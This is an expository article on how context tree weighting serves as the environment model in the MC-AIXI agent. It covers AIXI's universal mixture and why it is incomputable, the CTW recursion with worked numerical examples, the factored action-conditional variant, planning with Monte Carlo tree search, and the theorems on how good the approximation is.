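# Context Tree Weighting as the Environment Model in MC-AIXI

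## AIXI's universal mixture and context tree weighting

Context tree weighting (CTW) is an algorithm for predicting a sequence of bits. It averages the predictions of every model in a very large family, giving simpler models more weight, and computes the exact average without going through the models one at a time. Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens developed it in the early 1990s to compress data. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, also predicts by averaging over a family of models, but its family is all computable environments, and no computer can calculate that average.

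In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) kept the outline of AIXI but replaced its average over all computable environments with an extended version of CTW, and chose actions with a search that samples possible futures. They present the resulting agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. How good the approximation is depends largely on how CTW compares with the average it replaces.

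### AIXI's action rule

In each cycle of interaction with its environment, the agent takes an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Its only evidence is the history of earlier actions and percepts, and its goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Formally, an environment is a rule that gives the probability of any string of percepts for any string of actions, where an action cannot affect earlier percepts. The next percept may depend on the whole history. The agent's environment model is a rule of the same form, but it may differ from the true one.

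If the agent had the true environment's probabilities, choosing well would only be a matter of calculation. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, starts from that case and then puts a universal distribution, ξ, where the unknown true one stood. In the form that Veness and colleagues use, the action at cycle t is

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(xₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(xₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] · ξ(x₁…xₜ₊ₘ | a₁…aₜ₊ₘ)

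where a stands for actions, x for percepts, r for the rewards inside them, and m for the number of cycles the agent looks beyond the current one. The formula is easiest to read from the right. ξ gives the probability of the whole percept string, past and imagined future, and the bracket holds the reward which that future would bring. Each Σ adds up over the percepts that might arrive, and each max assumes that the agent will take its best action when it gets there. (The past is fixed, so its probability scales all the options equally and changes no choice.)

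The distribution ξ is the universal mixture:

ξ(x₁…xₙ | a₁…aₙ) = Σ(ρ) 2^(−K(ρ)) · ρ(x₁…xₙ | a₁…aₙ)

The sum runs over every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, which includes every computable environment and some others. K(ρ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ρ, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of its weight. The agent calculates the probability of the next percept by dividing ξ for the history with that percept added by ξ for the history alone. This is Bayes' rule, and it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted the history well, so the agent needs no separate learning rule.

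The rule thus has two parts that an engineer can replace separately, the alternation of max and Σ for planning and the mixture for prediction. The mixture is the harder part, since exact planning takes a lot of computation but only a finite amount. With two actions, four possible percepts and a horizon of ten cycles, there are 8¹⁰ paths to consider, about a billion, and sampling can reduce that number.

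### Why no computer can evaluate the mixture

Computing ξ exactly requires knowing, for every program, whether it reproduces the history. No general procedure can distinguish programs that take a very long time to print the next symbol from those that never print it, which is the halting problem. However, ξ is "lower semicomputable", meaning that a computer can approximate it from below. It runs more programs for longer and adds each program's weight to a total once that program reproduces the history. The total approaches ξ without exceeding it, but we can't tell from the calculation how far it is from ξ.

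A prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so it can rise or fall while both are still increasing. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that the predictions of the mixture without actions are limit computable, meaning that some program's successive guesses converge to them, but that no program can approach them steadily from one side.

Choosing actions adds further computability problems. Hutter's 2003 paper describes AIXI as "only asymptotically computable", but Leike and Hutter showed that under the standard definition with an infinite horizon, the agent is not even limit computable. One cause is ties. If two actions have exactly the same value, either will do, but no finite computation can establish that the values are equal and not merely very close. The other cause is how the standard definition handles value over an infinite future. Leike and Hutter addressed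 both by changing the definition of value and allowing a tolerance of ε in the choice of action. The resulting agent is limit computable, although there is still no way to know when its current answer has become a good one.

Hutter had already proposed a computable variant, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps. Its computation time is on the order of t · 2^l. Even a limit of 100 bits, which is far too short for most interesting programs, makes the factor 2^l about 10³⁰. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, describes brute-force approximations as mainly of theoretical interest for this sort of reason, and cites the work of Veness and colleagues as a more sophisticated approximation.

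A practical replacement for AIXI's universal mixture has to leave out most of the environments. Veness and colleagues wanted the replacement to remain a Bayesian mixture, cover a large class of models, and favour simple ones, as AIXI does. A mixture supplies the probabilities the action rule needs, and it predicts well whenever one of its members does and that member's starting weight is not too small. The class should be large because no weighting will help if it contains no good model of the environment. The obvious way to maintain a mixture is to update every model after every percept, but the time this takes grows with the number of models. CTW avoids having to update each model separately. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, still present it as the efficient way to do the Bayesian updating.

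### Compressing data by averaging over trees

*The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) addresses the problem of compressing a string of bits from an unknown source, with no agent involved. Arithmetic coding turns any assignment of probabilities to strings into a code, in which a string with probability P gets a codeword less than log₂(1/P) + 2 bits long. Good compression therefore requires assigning high probability to the string that actually occurs.

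Before context tree weighting, the usual methods estimated from the data which recent bits mattered and predicted as if that estimate were right. They needed tuning constants that had no effect in the long run but mattered a good deal for files of realistic length. Willems and colleagues instead averaged over all the possibilities. Boris Ryabko had suggested such averaging in the 1980s, but the known ways of doing it required complicated updates, while context tree weighting had a simple one. Willems and colleagues presented the method at a symposium in San Antonio in January 1993, and the 1995 paper won the IEEE Information Theory Society's 1996 Paper Award, according to TU Eindhoven's *Context-Tree Weighting Project*.

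The models in the average are prediction suffix trees. These are binary trees in which the most recent bits of the history select a path down from the root. The last bit picks the first branch, the bit before it picks the second, and so on until the path reaches a leaf, which holds the probability that the next bit is 1. In a small example tree that both papers use, the leaf for histories ending in 1 holds 0.1. If the last bit is 0, the prediction also depends on the bit before it, and the leaf holds 0.3 if that bit is 1 and 0.5 if it is 0. After 1110, the next bit is therefore 1 with probability 0.3. Veness and colleagues write the most recent bit first, so they label the leaves 1, 01 and 00, while the 1995 paper writes the most recent bit last. The context depth D is the maximum number of bits that any tree may use.

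An actual source comes with neither the tree nor the numbers at its leaves. The numbers are the easier half. Each leaf keeps count of the bits that have followed its context, and after a zeros and b ones the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) estimator puts the probability that the next bit is 1 at

(b + 1/2) / (a + b + 1)

With no data, the estimated probability of a one is 1/2. After three zeros and no ones it is 1/8, and it never reaches 0 or 1. The formula is itself a Bayesian average over every possible value θ of the leaf's probability, with a prior density proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). Multiplying the successive predictions gives the KT probability of all the bits a leaf has seen. The order of the bits doesn't affect this probability, so each leaf needs only two counters.

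CTW assigns the unknown tree a prior based on a binary code for trees. Starting from the root, the code has a 1 for each node that splits and a 0 for each leaf, except that leaves at depth D get no symbol because they cannot split. A tree's prior weight is 2^(−code length). The small tree above has the code 10100 if D is 3 and 101 if D is 2, so its prior is 1/32 or 1/8. The priors of all the trees sum to 1.

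Paulichen and Freguglia (2026), in *Context Tree Prior Distributions based on Node Weighting with exact Bayes Factors*, describe the same prior as a random process, which is perhaps easier to picture. A fair coin toss decides whether the root becomes a leaf or splits. Each child then gets its own toss, until depth D, where every node is a leaf. The tree that uses no history therefore gets half of the prior probability, however large D is.

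What remains is to add up, over all the trees, the prior times the probability that the tree gives to the data. CTW does this on a single context tree, the full binary tree of depth D, in which every node, and not just every leaf, keeps the two counts. Let KT(n) be the KT probability of the bits seen at node n. The weighted probability W(n) equals KT(n) if n lies at depth D. Otherwise it is

W(n) = ½ KT(n) + ½ W(n0) · W(n1)

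where n0 and n1 are the two children of n. The value at the root is the mixture over all the trees. To see why, consider what a tree can look like from node n downwards. Either it stops there, and all the bits seen at n share one estimator, or it splits, and then it consists of some subtree on one side combined with some subtree on the other. If W(n0) and W(n1) are already sums over all the possible subtrees on their sides, multiplying them out produces one term for every combination. Each ½ pays for one symbol of the code. Working upwards from the leaves, the argument covers the whole tree.

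### A four-bit example

With D = 2 and the history 1001, the first two bits serve only as context, so CTW predicts the third bit, 0, and the fourth bit, 1. The third bit follows a 0 that was preceded by a 1, so CTW counts it at the root, node 0 and node 01. The fourth bit follows two 0s, so CTW counts it at the root, node 0 and node 00. A node's KT probability is 1 if no bits have been counted there, 1/2 after one bit, and 1/2 · 1/4 = 1/8 after one 0 and one 1.

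| Node | Bits seen | KT | Weighted probability W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 and 11 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0, 1 | 1/8 | ½ · 1/8 + ½ · (1/2 · 1/2) = 3/16 |
| 1 | none | 1 | ½ · 1 + ½ · (1 · 1) = 1 |
| root | 0, 1 | 1/8 | ½ · 1/8 + ½ · (3/16 · 1) = 5/32 |

At this depth there are only five possible trees, few enough to check the result by hand.

| Leaves | Code | Prior | Probability of the two bits | Prior × probability |
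|---|---|---|---|---|
| root only | 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| 1, 0 | 100 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| 11, 10, 0 | 110 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| 1, 01, 00 | 101 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/32 |
| 11, 10, 01, 00 | 111 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/32 |

The last column adds up to 5/32, the value that the recursion gives at the root.

The root probability was 1/2 after the third bit and 5/32 after the fourth, so CTW had given probability (5/32) / (1/2) = 5/16 to the fourth bit being a 1. This is the weighted average of the five trees' predictions. All five had given the third bit probability 1/2, so their weights were still the prior ones. Three of them, with 3/4 of the total weight, use the same leaf for both bits. That leaf had recorded a single 0, so these trees gave probability 1/4 to a 1. The other two use a new leaf for the fourth bit, so they gave probability 1/2 to a 1. The average is 3/4 · 1/4 + 1/4 · 1/2 = 5/16.

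After the 1 arrives, the weight of the tree without context falls from 1/2 to 2/5, and the weight of each of the two trees that separate 00 from 01 rises from 1/8 to 1/5. The shift is modest, as expected from two bits of evidence.

Willems and colleagues give a longer example, the string 0110100 after the context 010. The small tree described earlier, with leaf probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, assigns this string probability 0.00595. CTW with D = 3 is given neither the tree nor its leaf probabilities, and assigns the string 95/32768, or about 0.0029. It therefore needs about one more bit to encode the string than a coder that knows the source.

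### What the recursion saves

A tree of depth at most D is either a single leaf or a pair of trees of depth at most D − 1. The number of such trees is therefore one more than the square of the number for depth D − 1, so it grows doubly exponentially with D. The work of processing a new bit grows linearly, because the bit changes the counts only along one path from the root to depth D, and nodes off that path keep their stored values.

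| Context depth D | Trees in the mixture | Nodes one update touches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 26 | 4 |
| 4 | 677 | 5 |
| 5 | 458,330 | 6 |

At depth 10 there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁸¹ trees, and an update touches 11 nodes. (Paulichen and Freguglia print 10²¹⁷ for this depth, which does not fit the recurrence they give.) Prediction takes one more pass along the same path, in which the program recomputes the root as if the next bit were a 0 and compares it with the old value. The full context tree has 2^(D+1) − 1 nodes, but the program can create each node when a bit first reaches it, so memory holds at most T(D + 1) nodes after T bits. These counts treat each arithmetic operation as one step. The exact fractions get longer as the data grow, and the 1995 paper does not account for the extra computation.

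Statisticians have since restated this in explicitly Bayesian terms. Kontoyiannis (2022), in *Context-Tree Weighting and Bayesian Context Trees*, treats the number at the root as the probability of the data averaged over all models and parameters. Willems and colleagues had already called their method a "double mixture", over trees and over the probabilities at the leaves. The newer work makes it clearer which features of CTW are essential. Paulichen and Freguglia show that the same kind of upward pass gives exact sums for any prior that is, up to a constant, a product of weights, one for each leaf of the tree. CTW is the case with weight 1/4 for a leaf above the maximum depth and 1/2 for a leaf at that depth. The documentation of the R package *bacontrees* (2026) gives the same weights and states that the result exactly equals the original CTW probability.

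The fast computation does not depend on preferring small trees. Willems and colleagues already described a variant that gives all trees the same weight. At depth 4, encoding each of the 677 trees then takes log₂ 677, or about 9.4 bits, whereas the standard prior uses 1 bit for the tree without context and 15 for the full one. Paulichen and Freguglia object that the standard prior's coin tosses at the nodes give only indirect control over the shape of the whole tree. For example, someone who expects a pattern to repeat every l steps cannot easily build that into the prior, and their leaf weights are meant to make that possible.

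CTW still requires a choice of maximum depth D. Shi and Rojas (2026), in *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory*, picked CTW for a statistical problem partly because D only has to be at least as large as the source's true memory, since CTW averages over trees of every depth up to D. If D is too small, no tree in the mixture can capture dependence on older bits. An agent can reach this limit after only a few cycles, because D counts bits and a single cycle of action and percept can take up many of them.

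## How the method was adapted to an acting agent

CTW predicts a single string of bits. An agent's history can also be encoded as a string of bits, but some of those bits encode the agent's own actions, and an environment model only has to predict the percepts. Veness and colleagues first stopped CTW from predicting actions, and later gave each percept bit its own context tree.

### Conditioning on actions

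Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) took the first step in a conference paper, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, which describes action-conditional CTW. They write each cycle as the bits of the action followed by the bits of the percept. When the agent acts, the program only appends the action's bits to the history. Then, for each percept bit in order, it computes a prediction from the context tree, observes the actual bit, updates the counts along that bit's path and appends the bit to the history. Action bits therefore help to select the path through the tree, but they never enter the KT counts.

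The recursion at the nodes stays the same, but the value at the root is now the probability of the percepts given the actions, which AIXI's action rule requires.

For example, suppose that actions and percepts are one bit each, the percept always copies the action, and the context depth is 1. In action-conditional CTW, node 1 counts only percepts that followed the action 1, which are all ones. After ten of them, the node's estimated probability of another 1 is 10.5/11, or about 0.95. At the same node, ordinary CTW run on the whole string would also count actions that followed a percept of 1. If the agent chooses its actions by tossing a coin, three quarters of the bits that follow a 1 are ones, so the estimate settles at 0.75.

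A deeper tree would fix much of this, because the string can only change from 0 to 1 or back between a percept and the next action, so a change marks where a cycle begins. Depth does not fix a second problem, which is that a mixture that predicts whole histories gives more weight to models that predict the agent's actions well. If two models make identical predictions about percepts, but one gives each of the agent's actions probability 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5, then after ten actions the first model's weight relative to the second has grown by a factor of 1.8¹⁰, about 357. The agent has still learned nothing that distinguishes them as models of the environment.

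### Mixtures that also predict the actions

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied this second problem for AIXI itself. Their motive was that a real agent is part of the world it models, so one might want it to explain its own actions by the same rules as everything else. The most direct way is to replace AIXI's mixture over environments with a universal mixture over joint histories of actions and percepts, which gives an agent they call joint AIXI. Its weights depend on how probable each model made the actions, so it treats each action it considers as evidence about which world it is in.

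The counterexample is the copying environment, where every percept equals the action before it. For some sequence of actions, the probability that the joint mixture gives to the whole string of percepts provably falls towards 0. AIXI's own mixture cannot fail in this way because it includes the copying environment, which gives the string probability 1. The mixture's probability therefore never drops below that environment's starting weight.

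The proof uses an older result about prediction without an agent. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, considered sequences in which every even bit repeats the bit before it and the odd bits are arbitrary. They showed that the universal mixture can fail to learn even this pattern. The failure has to do with programs that stop producing output, which make the probabilities of the two possible next bits add up to less than 1. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 lets the mixture learn the pattern, along with every other computable rule for selected bits. Wyeth and Hutter use this to show that a rescaled joint mixture learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions, but they leave open the case of environments with randomness. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, has since proved a result that covers random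 rules, but for a different predictor, one with access to a reflective oracle. This is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult it.

The counterexample does not carry over directly to CTW, because CTW's probabilities always add up to 1. The counterexample also requires actions picked to cause trouble, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever pick them. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that joint AIXI was meant to illustrate the failures of this approach, not to solve them. But the result shows that a joint model doesn't automatically inherit the guarantees of a mixture over environments, even when its class contains everything computable. Suwandi (2026) makes the same point in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* about models trained on whole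 transcripts of an agent's behaviour.

Action-conditional CTW avoids the difficulty because every tree takes the actions as given, so only percepts, and not the agent's choice of action, can change the weights.

### One tree for each percept bit

The second step deals with a weakness that is easiest to see in Tiger, a standard test problem. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. The agent can listen, open the left door or open the right door. Listening gives a reward of −1 and an observation that correctly identifies the tiger's door with probability 0.85. Opening the door with the gold gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100.

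Veness and colleagues encode each cycle of the Tiger problem with 2 bits for the action, 2 for the observation and 7 for the reward. They shift the rewards so that none is negative. If the shift is 100, the possible rewards become 0, 99 and 110, or 0000000, 1100011 and 1101110 in binary. If the code for listening is 00 and the code for hearing the tiger on the left is 01, a cycle with that action and observation is 00 01 1100011.

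With a single tree, all nine percept bits share the same nodes, and nothing in the context marks which of the nine comes next. After the bits 00, for example, the next bit could be the first bit of the observation, since 00 is the code for listening. It could also be the fifth bit of the reward 1100011, which is a 0, or the sixth, which is a 1. A tree can separate these cases by using more bits of context, but it then needs more leaves, so each leaf has less data and the tree has a lower prior. Veness and colleagues call this problem a loss of type information. A designer could choose codes that make every position recognisable, but Veness and colleagues wanted the agent to work with arbitrary codes.

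One alternative was a version of CTW that treats each whole percept as a single symbol. This avoids confusing bits at different positions in the percept, but it discards the structure within the percept. The tic-tac-toe problem used to test MC-AIXI has 19,683 possible observations, and this version would treat two boards that differ in one square as no more alike than any other two.

Factored action-conditional CTW (FAC-CTW) keeps k context trees, one for each of the k bits in a percept. The i-th tree predicts only the i-th bit and has depth D + i − 1. The extra i − 1 levels cover the earlier bits of the same percept, so every tree can use the same D bits of history from before the percept began.

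A model of the environment is now a combination of k prediction suffix trees, M₁ to Mₖ. The prior treats their structures as independent, so the weight of a combination is the product of the weights of its trees. The probability that the combination gives to the data is also a product, since each tree accounts for the bits in one position. The sum over all combinations therefore splits into separate sums:

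P(percepts | actions) = Π(i = 1…k) [ Σ(Mᵢ) 2^(−Γ(Mᵢ)) · P(bits in position i | Mᵢ, the other bits, actions) ]

where Γ is the length of a tree's code. With D = 2 and k = 2, there are 5 possible trees for the first bit and 26 for the second, which makes 130 combinations. Multiplying a sum of 5 terms by a sum of 26 gives all 130 products at once, and CTW supplies each of the two sums.

FAC-CTW's prior treats the trees' structures as independent. The bits can still depend on one another, because each tree's context includes the preceding percept bits. However, FAC-CTW does not share evidence about structure between bit positions, so evidence that the first bit depends on the action does not raise the prior probability that the second does.

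### One cycle of Tiger

For Tiger, Veness and colleagues set D to 96. The cycle in which the agent listens then goes through the model as follows.

| Bits | Value | Tree that predicts them | Change to the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 00 | none | none |
| Observation, first bit | 0 | tree 1, depth 96 | tree 1 counts a 0 |
| Observation, second bit | 1 | tree 2, depth 97 | tree 2 counts a 1 |
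| Reward, seven bits | 1100011 | trees 3 to 9, depths 98 to 104 | each tree counts its own bit |

The model's probability for the whole percept is the product of the nine predictions.

The last reward bit is easy to predict because the two bits before it determine its value. It is 0 if the sixth bit is 0, and otherwise it is the opposite of the fifth, so a tree with three leaves is enough. The first reward bit is much harder to predict. It is 0 only if the agent has opened the door with the tiger, so after a door opens, a good prediction requires information the agent heard in earlier cycles.

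A suffix tree cannot skip bits. The path for the first reward bit must pass through the eleven bits of the current observation, the current action and the previous reward before it reaches the previous cycle's observation in bits twelve and thirteen. The prior probability that a given path splits thirteen times is 1/8,192, and combining two earlier observations takes 24 splits. The data can outweigh this low prior, because the penalty applies only once, while better predictions keep adding to the model's weight. A depth of 96 covers the current action, eight complete earlier cycles and part of a ninth.

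### Learning inside an imagined future

The planner, ρUCT, is a Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many possible futures of m cycles each and uses them to estimate how much reward each action brings. It favours actions that did well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried. Once a simulation goes beyond what the planner has already explored, it picks actions at random.

The planner only needs a way to draw percepts from the model, and FAC-CTW can draw them one bit at a time. If tree 1 gives probability 0.7 to a 1, the program draws a 1 with that probability, appends the result to the simulated history and moves on to tree 2. It never has to list the possible percepts. The largest test problem, a version of Pacman with 24 percept bits, has almost 17 million possible percepts, but a sample takes only 24 draws.

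The program also updates the trees with the imagined bits, as if they had occurred, so that later predictions reflect what the agent would have learned by that point. If the first draw at an empty leaf is a 1, the leaf's probability for another 1 rises from 1/2 to 3/4 in the same simulation. An untried action may therefore turn out reliably good in some simulations and reliably bad in others, and the search can find that trying it once is worth the risk.

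After each simulation, the trees must return to their earlier state. Veness and colleagues do this by undoing the simulated bits in reverse order. For each percept bit, the program finds the path through the tree again, removes the bit from the counts, divides the KT probabilities by the factor the bit contributed, and recomputes the weighted probabilities. This fully restores the trees because each node stores only counts and probabilities that depend on them. Copying the whole trees beforehand would be wasteful, and rebuilding them from the history would take longer as the history grew. Veness and colleagues also suggest copying only the nodes a simulation would change, updating those copies, and then discarding them.

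### Running costs

Processing a real percept takes time proportional to D times k, and simulating m cycles takes time proportional to D times k times m. Undoing the simulation takes about as long as running it. More exactly, an update of the i-th tree touches D + i nodes, so one percept touches kD + k(k + 1)/2 nodes in all. The table gives node counts for four of the test problems, with the settings that Veness and colleagues used while the agent was learning.

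| Problem | Percept bits k | Depth D | Horizon m | Complete past cycles in context | Nodes per real cycle | Nodes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 2 | 32 | 10 | 10 | 67 | 670 |
| Tiger | 9 | 96 | 5 | 8 | 909 | 4,545 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 21 | 64 | 9 | 2 | 1,575 | 14,175 |
| Pacman | 24 | 96 | 4 | 3 | 2,604 | 10,416 |

In Tiger, the nine separate trees touch 909 nodes per cycle, only slightly more than the 873 that a single tree of depth 96 would touch. Planning takes far more computation than learning. With 500 simulations per decision, the Tiger agent updates about 2.3 million nodes to choose one action, and then has to undo those updates.

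None of these figures depends on how long the agent has been running, which is why Veness and colleagues considered runs of millions of cycles reasonable. Memory use does grow, as in ordinary CTW. In Tiger, the tree gains at most 909 nodes per cycle, or about 45 million over 50,000 cycles, but the actual number is smaller because contexts recur.

### Why the agent needs forced exploration

An ideal Bayesian planner needs no separate rule for exploration. It plans over its whole remaining lifetime and updates its model within each future it simulates, so it tries an unfamiliar action whenever the expected benefit of the information outweighs the expected loss of reward. ρUCT would do the same with enough computation, but MC-AIXI-CTW has only enough to plan over a short, fixed horizon.

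Suppose an experiment lowers the agent's reward by 1 now and raises it by 0.2 in every later cycle. With a horizon of five cycles, including the current one, the planner counts a gain of 0.8, which is less than the loss, so it rejects the experiment. Over 10,000 cycles the gain would be about 2,000. The agent will repeat this mistake every cycle because the horizon moves forward with it.

Improving the model's predictions for actions the agent already takes would not correct its errors about untried actions. In an example from Suwandi, a safe action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. Another action gives the same reward with probability 9/10, but the model estimates 1/10. If the agent has only ever taken the safe action, the model's predictions for that action can be exactly right, and the planner will still choose it and get 0.4 less reward per choice on average than it could. A context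 tree can make a similar error. Its nodes for an untried action are empty, so it predicts that action's results partly from uninformed estimates of 1/2 and partly from counts recorded for other actions.

Veness and colleagues therefore sometimes override the planner with a random action while the agent is learning. They do this at cycle t with probability εγᵗ, which shrinks as t grows. In Tiger, ε is 0.99 and γ is 0.9999, so nearly all of the first actions are random. This probability falls to about 36% after 10,000 cycles and 0.7% after 50,000. They set ε and γ separately for each problem. In the one-dimensional maze, random actions drop below 1% within 500 cycles, while in tic-tac-toe they still make up 37% after a million. AIXI does not specify these values, so this part of the agent's learning depends on the designer's judgement about each problem.

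Random actions are also a poor way to find long plans. In another of Suwandi's examples, the agent has two actions and its model is wrong about only one sequence of L actions. Random choice produces that sequence with probability 2^(−L), which is about one in a million for twenty actions. Veness and colleagues list exploration and the restricted class of models as their agent's two main limitations. Exploration methods with proven guarantees already existed for environments whose state the agent can observe directly, but Veness and colleagues did not know whether similar methods could work for a Bayesian agent that has only its history.

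## What has been proved about the approximation

Veness and colleagues proved results first about prediction, then about estimates of future reward, and finally about the choice of actions. Each set of results requires more assumptions than the one before, and the last set does not fully apply to the agent they built.

### How much error a mixture can make

Theorem 1 of Veness and colleagues applies to any Bayesian mixture of environment models. Let μ be the true environment, ξ the mixture and w(ρ) the starting weight of a model ρ in it. Over T cycles,

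expected total squared error of ξ ≤ min(ρ) [ ln(1/w(ρ)) + KL(μ ‖ ρ) ]

The squared error in one cycle is the squared difference between the probabilities that μ and ξ give to a percept, summed over all possible percepts. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares the probabilities that μ and ρ give to a whole string of T percepts. It is the logarithm of μ's probability divided by ρ's, averaged over the strings μ produces, and it is 0 if the two models agree.

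The proof has three steps. First, the squared error of a single prediction is never larger than its KL divergence. Second, the divergences of the single predictions add up to the divergence for the whole string. Third, the mixture assigns every string at least w(ρ) times the probability that ρ assigns it, so using the mixture in place of ρ adds at most ln(1/w(ρ)) to the divergence.

If the divergence of the best model grows more slowly than T, the average error per cycle goes to zero. If the divergence grows in proportion to T, the theorem allows a constant error in every cycle.

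AIXI's universal mixture contains every computable environment, so for a computable μ we can choose ρ = μ. The divergence is then 0 and the bound is K(μ) ln 2, however long the agent runs. If μ has a 100-bit program, the squared errors add up to at most about 69.

### The price of learning the leaf probabilities

FAC-CTW does not get a constant bound from Theorem 1. Its KT estimators never stop adjusting the leaf probabilities, so none of its models is exactly the true environment. Lemma 3 limits the damage. Suppose that a set of prediction suffix trees with fixed leaf probabilities describes the environment exactly. A tree with L leaves then adds at most

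L · (½ log₂(T/L) + 1) bits

to the divergence, once T is at least L. The ½ log₂ is roughly the number of binary digits to which the data can determine a leaf's probability, since the error of an estimate shrinks like one over the square root of the number of observations.

For a one-bit percept and D greater than 1, a tree with two leaves has the 3-bit code 100, and its two leaf probabilities add log₂(T/2) + 2 bits.

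| Cycles T | Tree | Leaf probabilities | Total bits | Total squared error, at most | Typical error in a probability, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 11 | 14 | 9.7 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 21 | 24 | 16.6 | 0.003 |

(The squared error is the number of bits times ln 2, and the typical error is a root mean square.) A thousand times more experience adds only ten bits. The cumulative error is O(log T), so the average error per cycle is O(log T / T). This holds for every stationary n-Markov environment, as long as D is large enough to cover the last n cycles. In such an environment, the next percept depends only on the current action and the last n cycles, and this dependence doesn't change over time.

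The logarithm in the bound reflects actual growth in the total error. If both leaves have a true probability of 1/2, the errors of the KT estimators alone add up to about 12 over a million cycles. AIXI avoids this growth when the probabilities have short descriptions, as 0.3 does. If a leaf's probability had no finite description, the universal mixture would have to approximate it with more and more digits, and its bound would also grow roughly logarithmically.

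### From predictions to values

A policy's value is its expected reward over the next H cycles, where H is the planning horizon. Theorem 2 bounds the difference between the value calculated with FAC-CTW and the true value, for any fixed policy. The expected squared difference, summed over the agent's life, is at most 2H³r²B, where r is the largest possible reward and B is the total number of bits from the previous calculation. An error in the probabilities of whole futures can change the value by up to H·r times as much, and squaring this gives the factor H²r². The remaining factor of H arises because each cycle's prediction error affects up to H value estimates.

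B grows logarithmically, so the average squared error still goes to zero, but the other factors can be large. With the two-leaf tree, a horizon of 5 and rewards of at most 1, values lie between 0 and 5, and the theorem allows a typical error of 1.9 after 1,000 cycles and 0.08 after a million.

The same bound is of little use when rewards range from 0 to 110, as in the Tiger problem. The combination that needs the fewest bits, nine trees with one leaf each, still needs 88 bits over 50,000 cycles. The bound then allows a typical value error of 73 points, while the penalty for listening is 1 point. The real errors may be much smaller, but the theorem wouldn't explain why.

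Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover Tiger either. While the agent only listens, the tiger stays where it is, so every observation remains relevant, however old, and no fixed number of past cycles is enough.

### The self-optimising result

Theorem 3 is about choosing actions, and it adds the condition that the environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy makes every possible stretch of n cycles recur forever. Intuitively, the agent can recover from any mistake. If an agent uses a mixture over a countable class of stationary, ergodic n-Markov environments and always plans to the end of its life, then its average reward approaches the best achievable average in each of these environments as its lifetime grows. Veness and colleagues call this property self-optimising.

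The proof treats the last n cycles as a single state, which turns the environment into a finite Markov decision process (MDP), where the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next. It then uses two results from Hutter's 2005 book. Self-optimising policies exist for ergodic MDPs, and if such policies exist for a class of environments, the Bayesian planner for that class is self-optimising. With Tiger's 11 bits per cycle, a memory of eight cycles gives up to 2⁸⁸ states, and the theorem contains no estimate of how long learning takes.

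Veness and colleagues use Theorem 3 to support the claim that MC-AIXI-CTW is self-optimising, but they concede that the argument "isn't completely rigorous". The theorem applies only to countable model classes, and FAC-CTW's class is uncountable because the KT estimator averages over every probability between 0 and 1. They argue that a fine grid of probabilities at each leaf would behave much like the KT estimator, and that floating-point arithmetic already approximates such a grid. This is reasonable, but the theorem would then cover only environments whose leaf probabilities lie on the grid. They left the extension to continuous mixtures as future work.

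The planning horizon is probably the more serious gap. The agent in Theorem 3 plans over its whole remaining life, but MC-AIXI-CTW planned only 2 to 12 cycles ahead in the main test problems and relied on forced exploration. Theorem 3 does not cover that combination.

The claim also assumes that ρUCT finds the best action if it runs enough simulations. Veness and colleagues took this from a 2006 proof by Kocsis and Szepesvári for UCT, the search method that ρUCT generalises. Shah and Xie (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, call that proof incomplete. To decide which action to simulate next, UCT adds to each action's average reward an exploration bonus that depends on the logarithm of the number of simulations. The logarithm comes from problems in which each option's rewards have a fixed distribution, but in a search tree the distribution shifts as the search changes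 its choices further down.

Shah and Xie proved convergence for an exploration bonus that uses a power of the number of simulations instead of a logarithm. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), their analysis covered deterministic dynamics, and later work extended it to random ones. The published ρUCT uses the logarithmic bonus, so these results do not directly apply to it.

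### Short programs that need large trees

These results all compare FAC-CTW with the true environment. None of them bounds FAC-CTW's distance from AIXI's universal mixture, which can be very large because AIXI's prior measures simplicity by the number of bits in a program, while FAC-CTW's prior uses the number of nodes in a tree.

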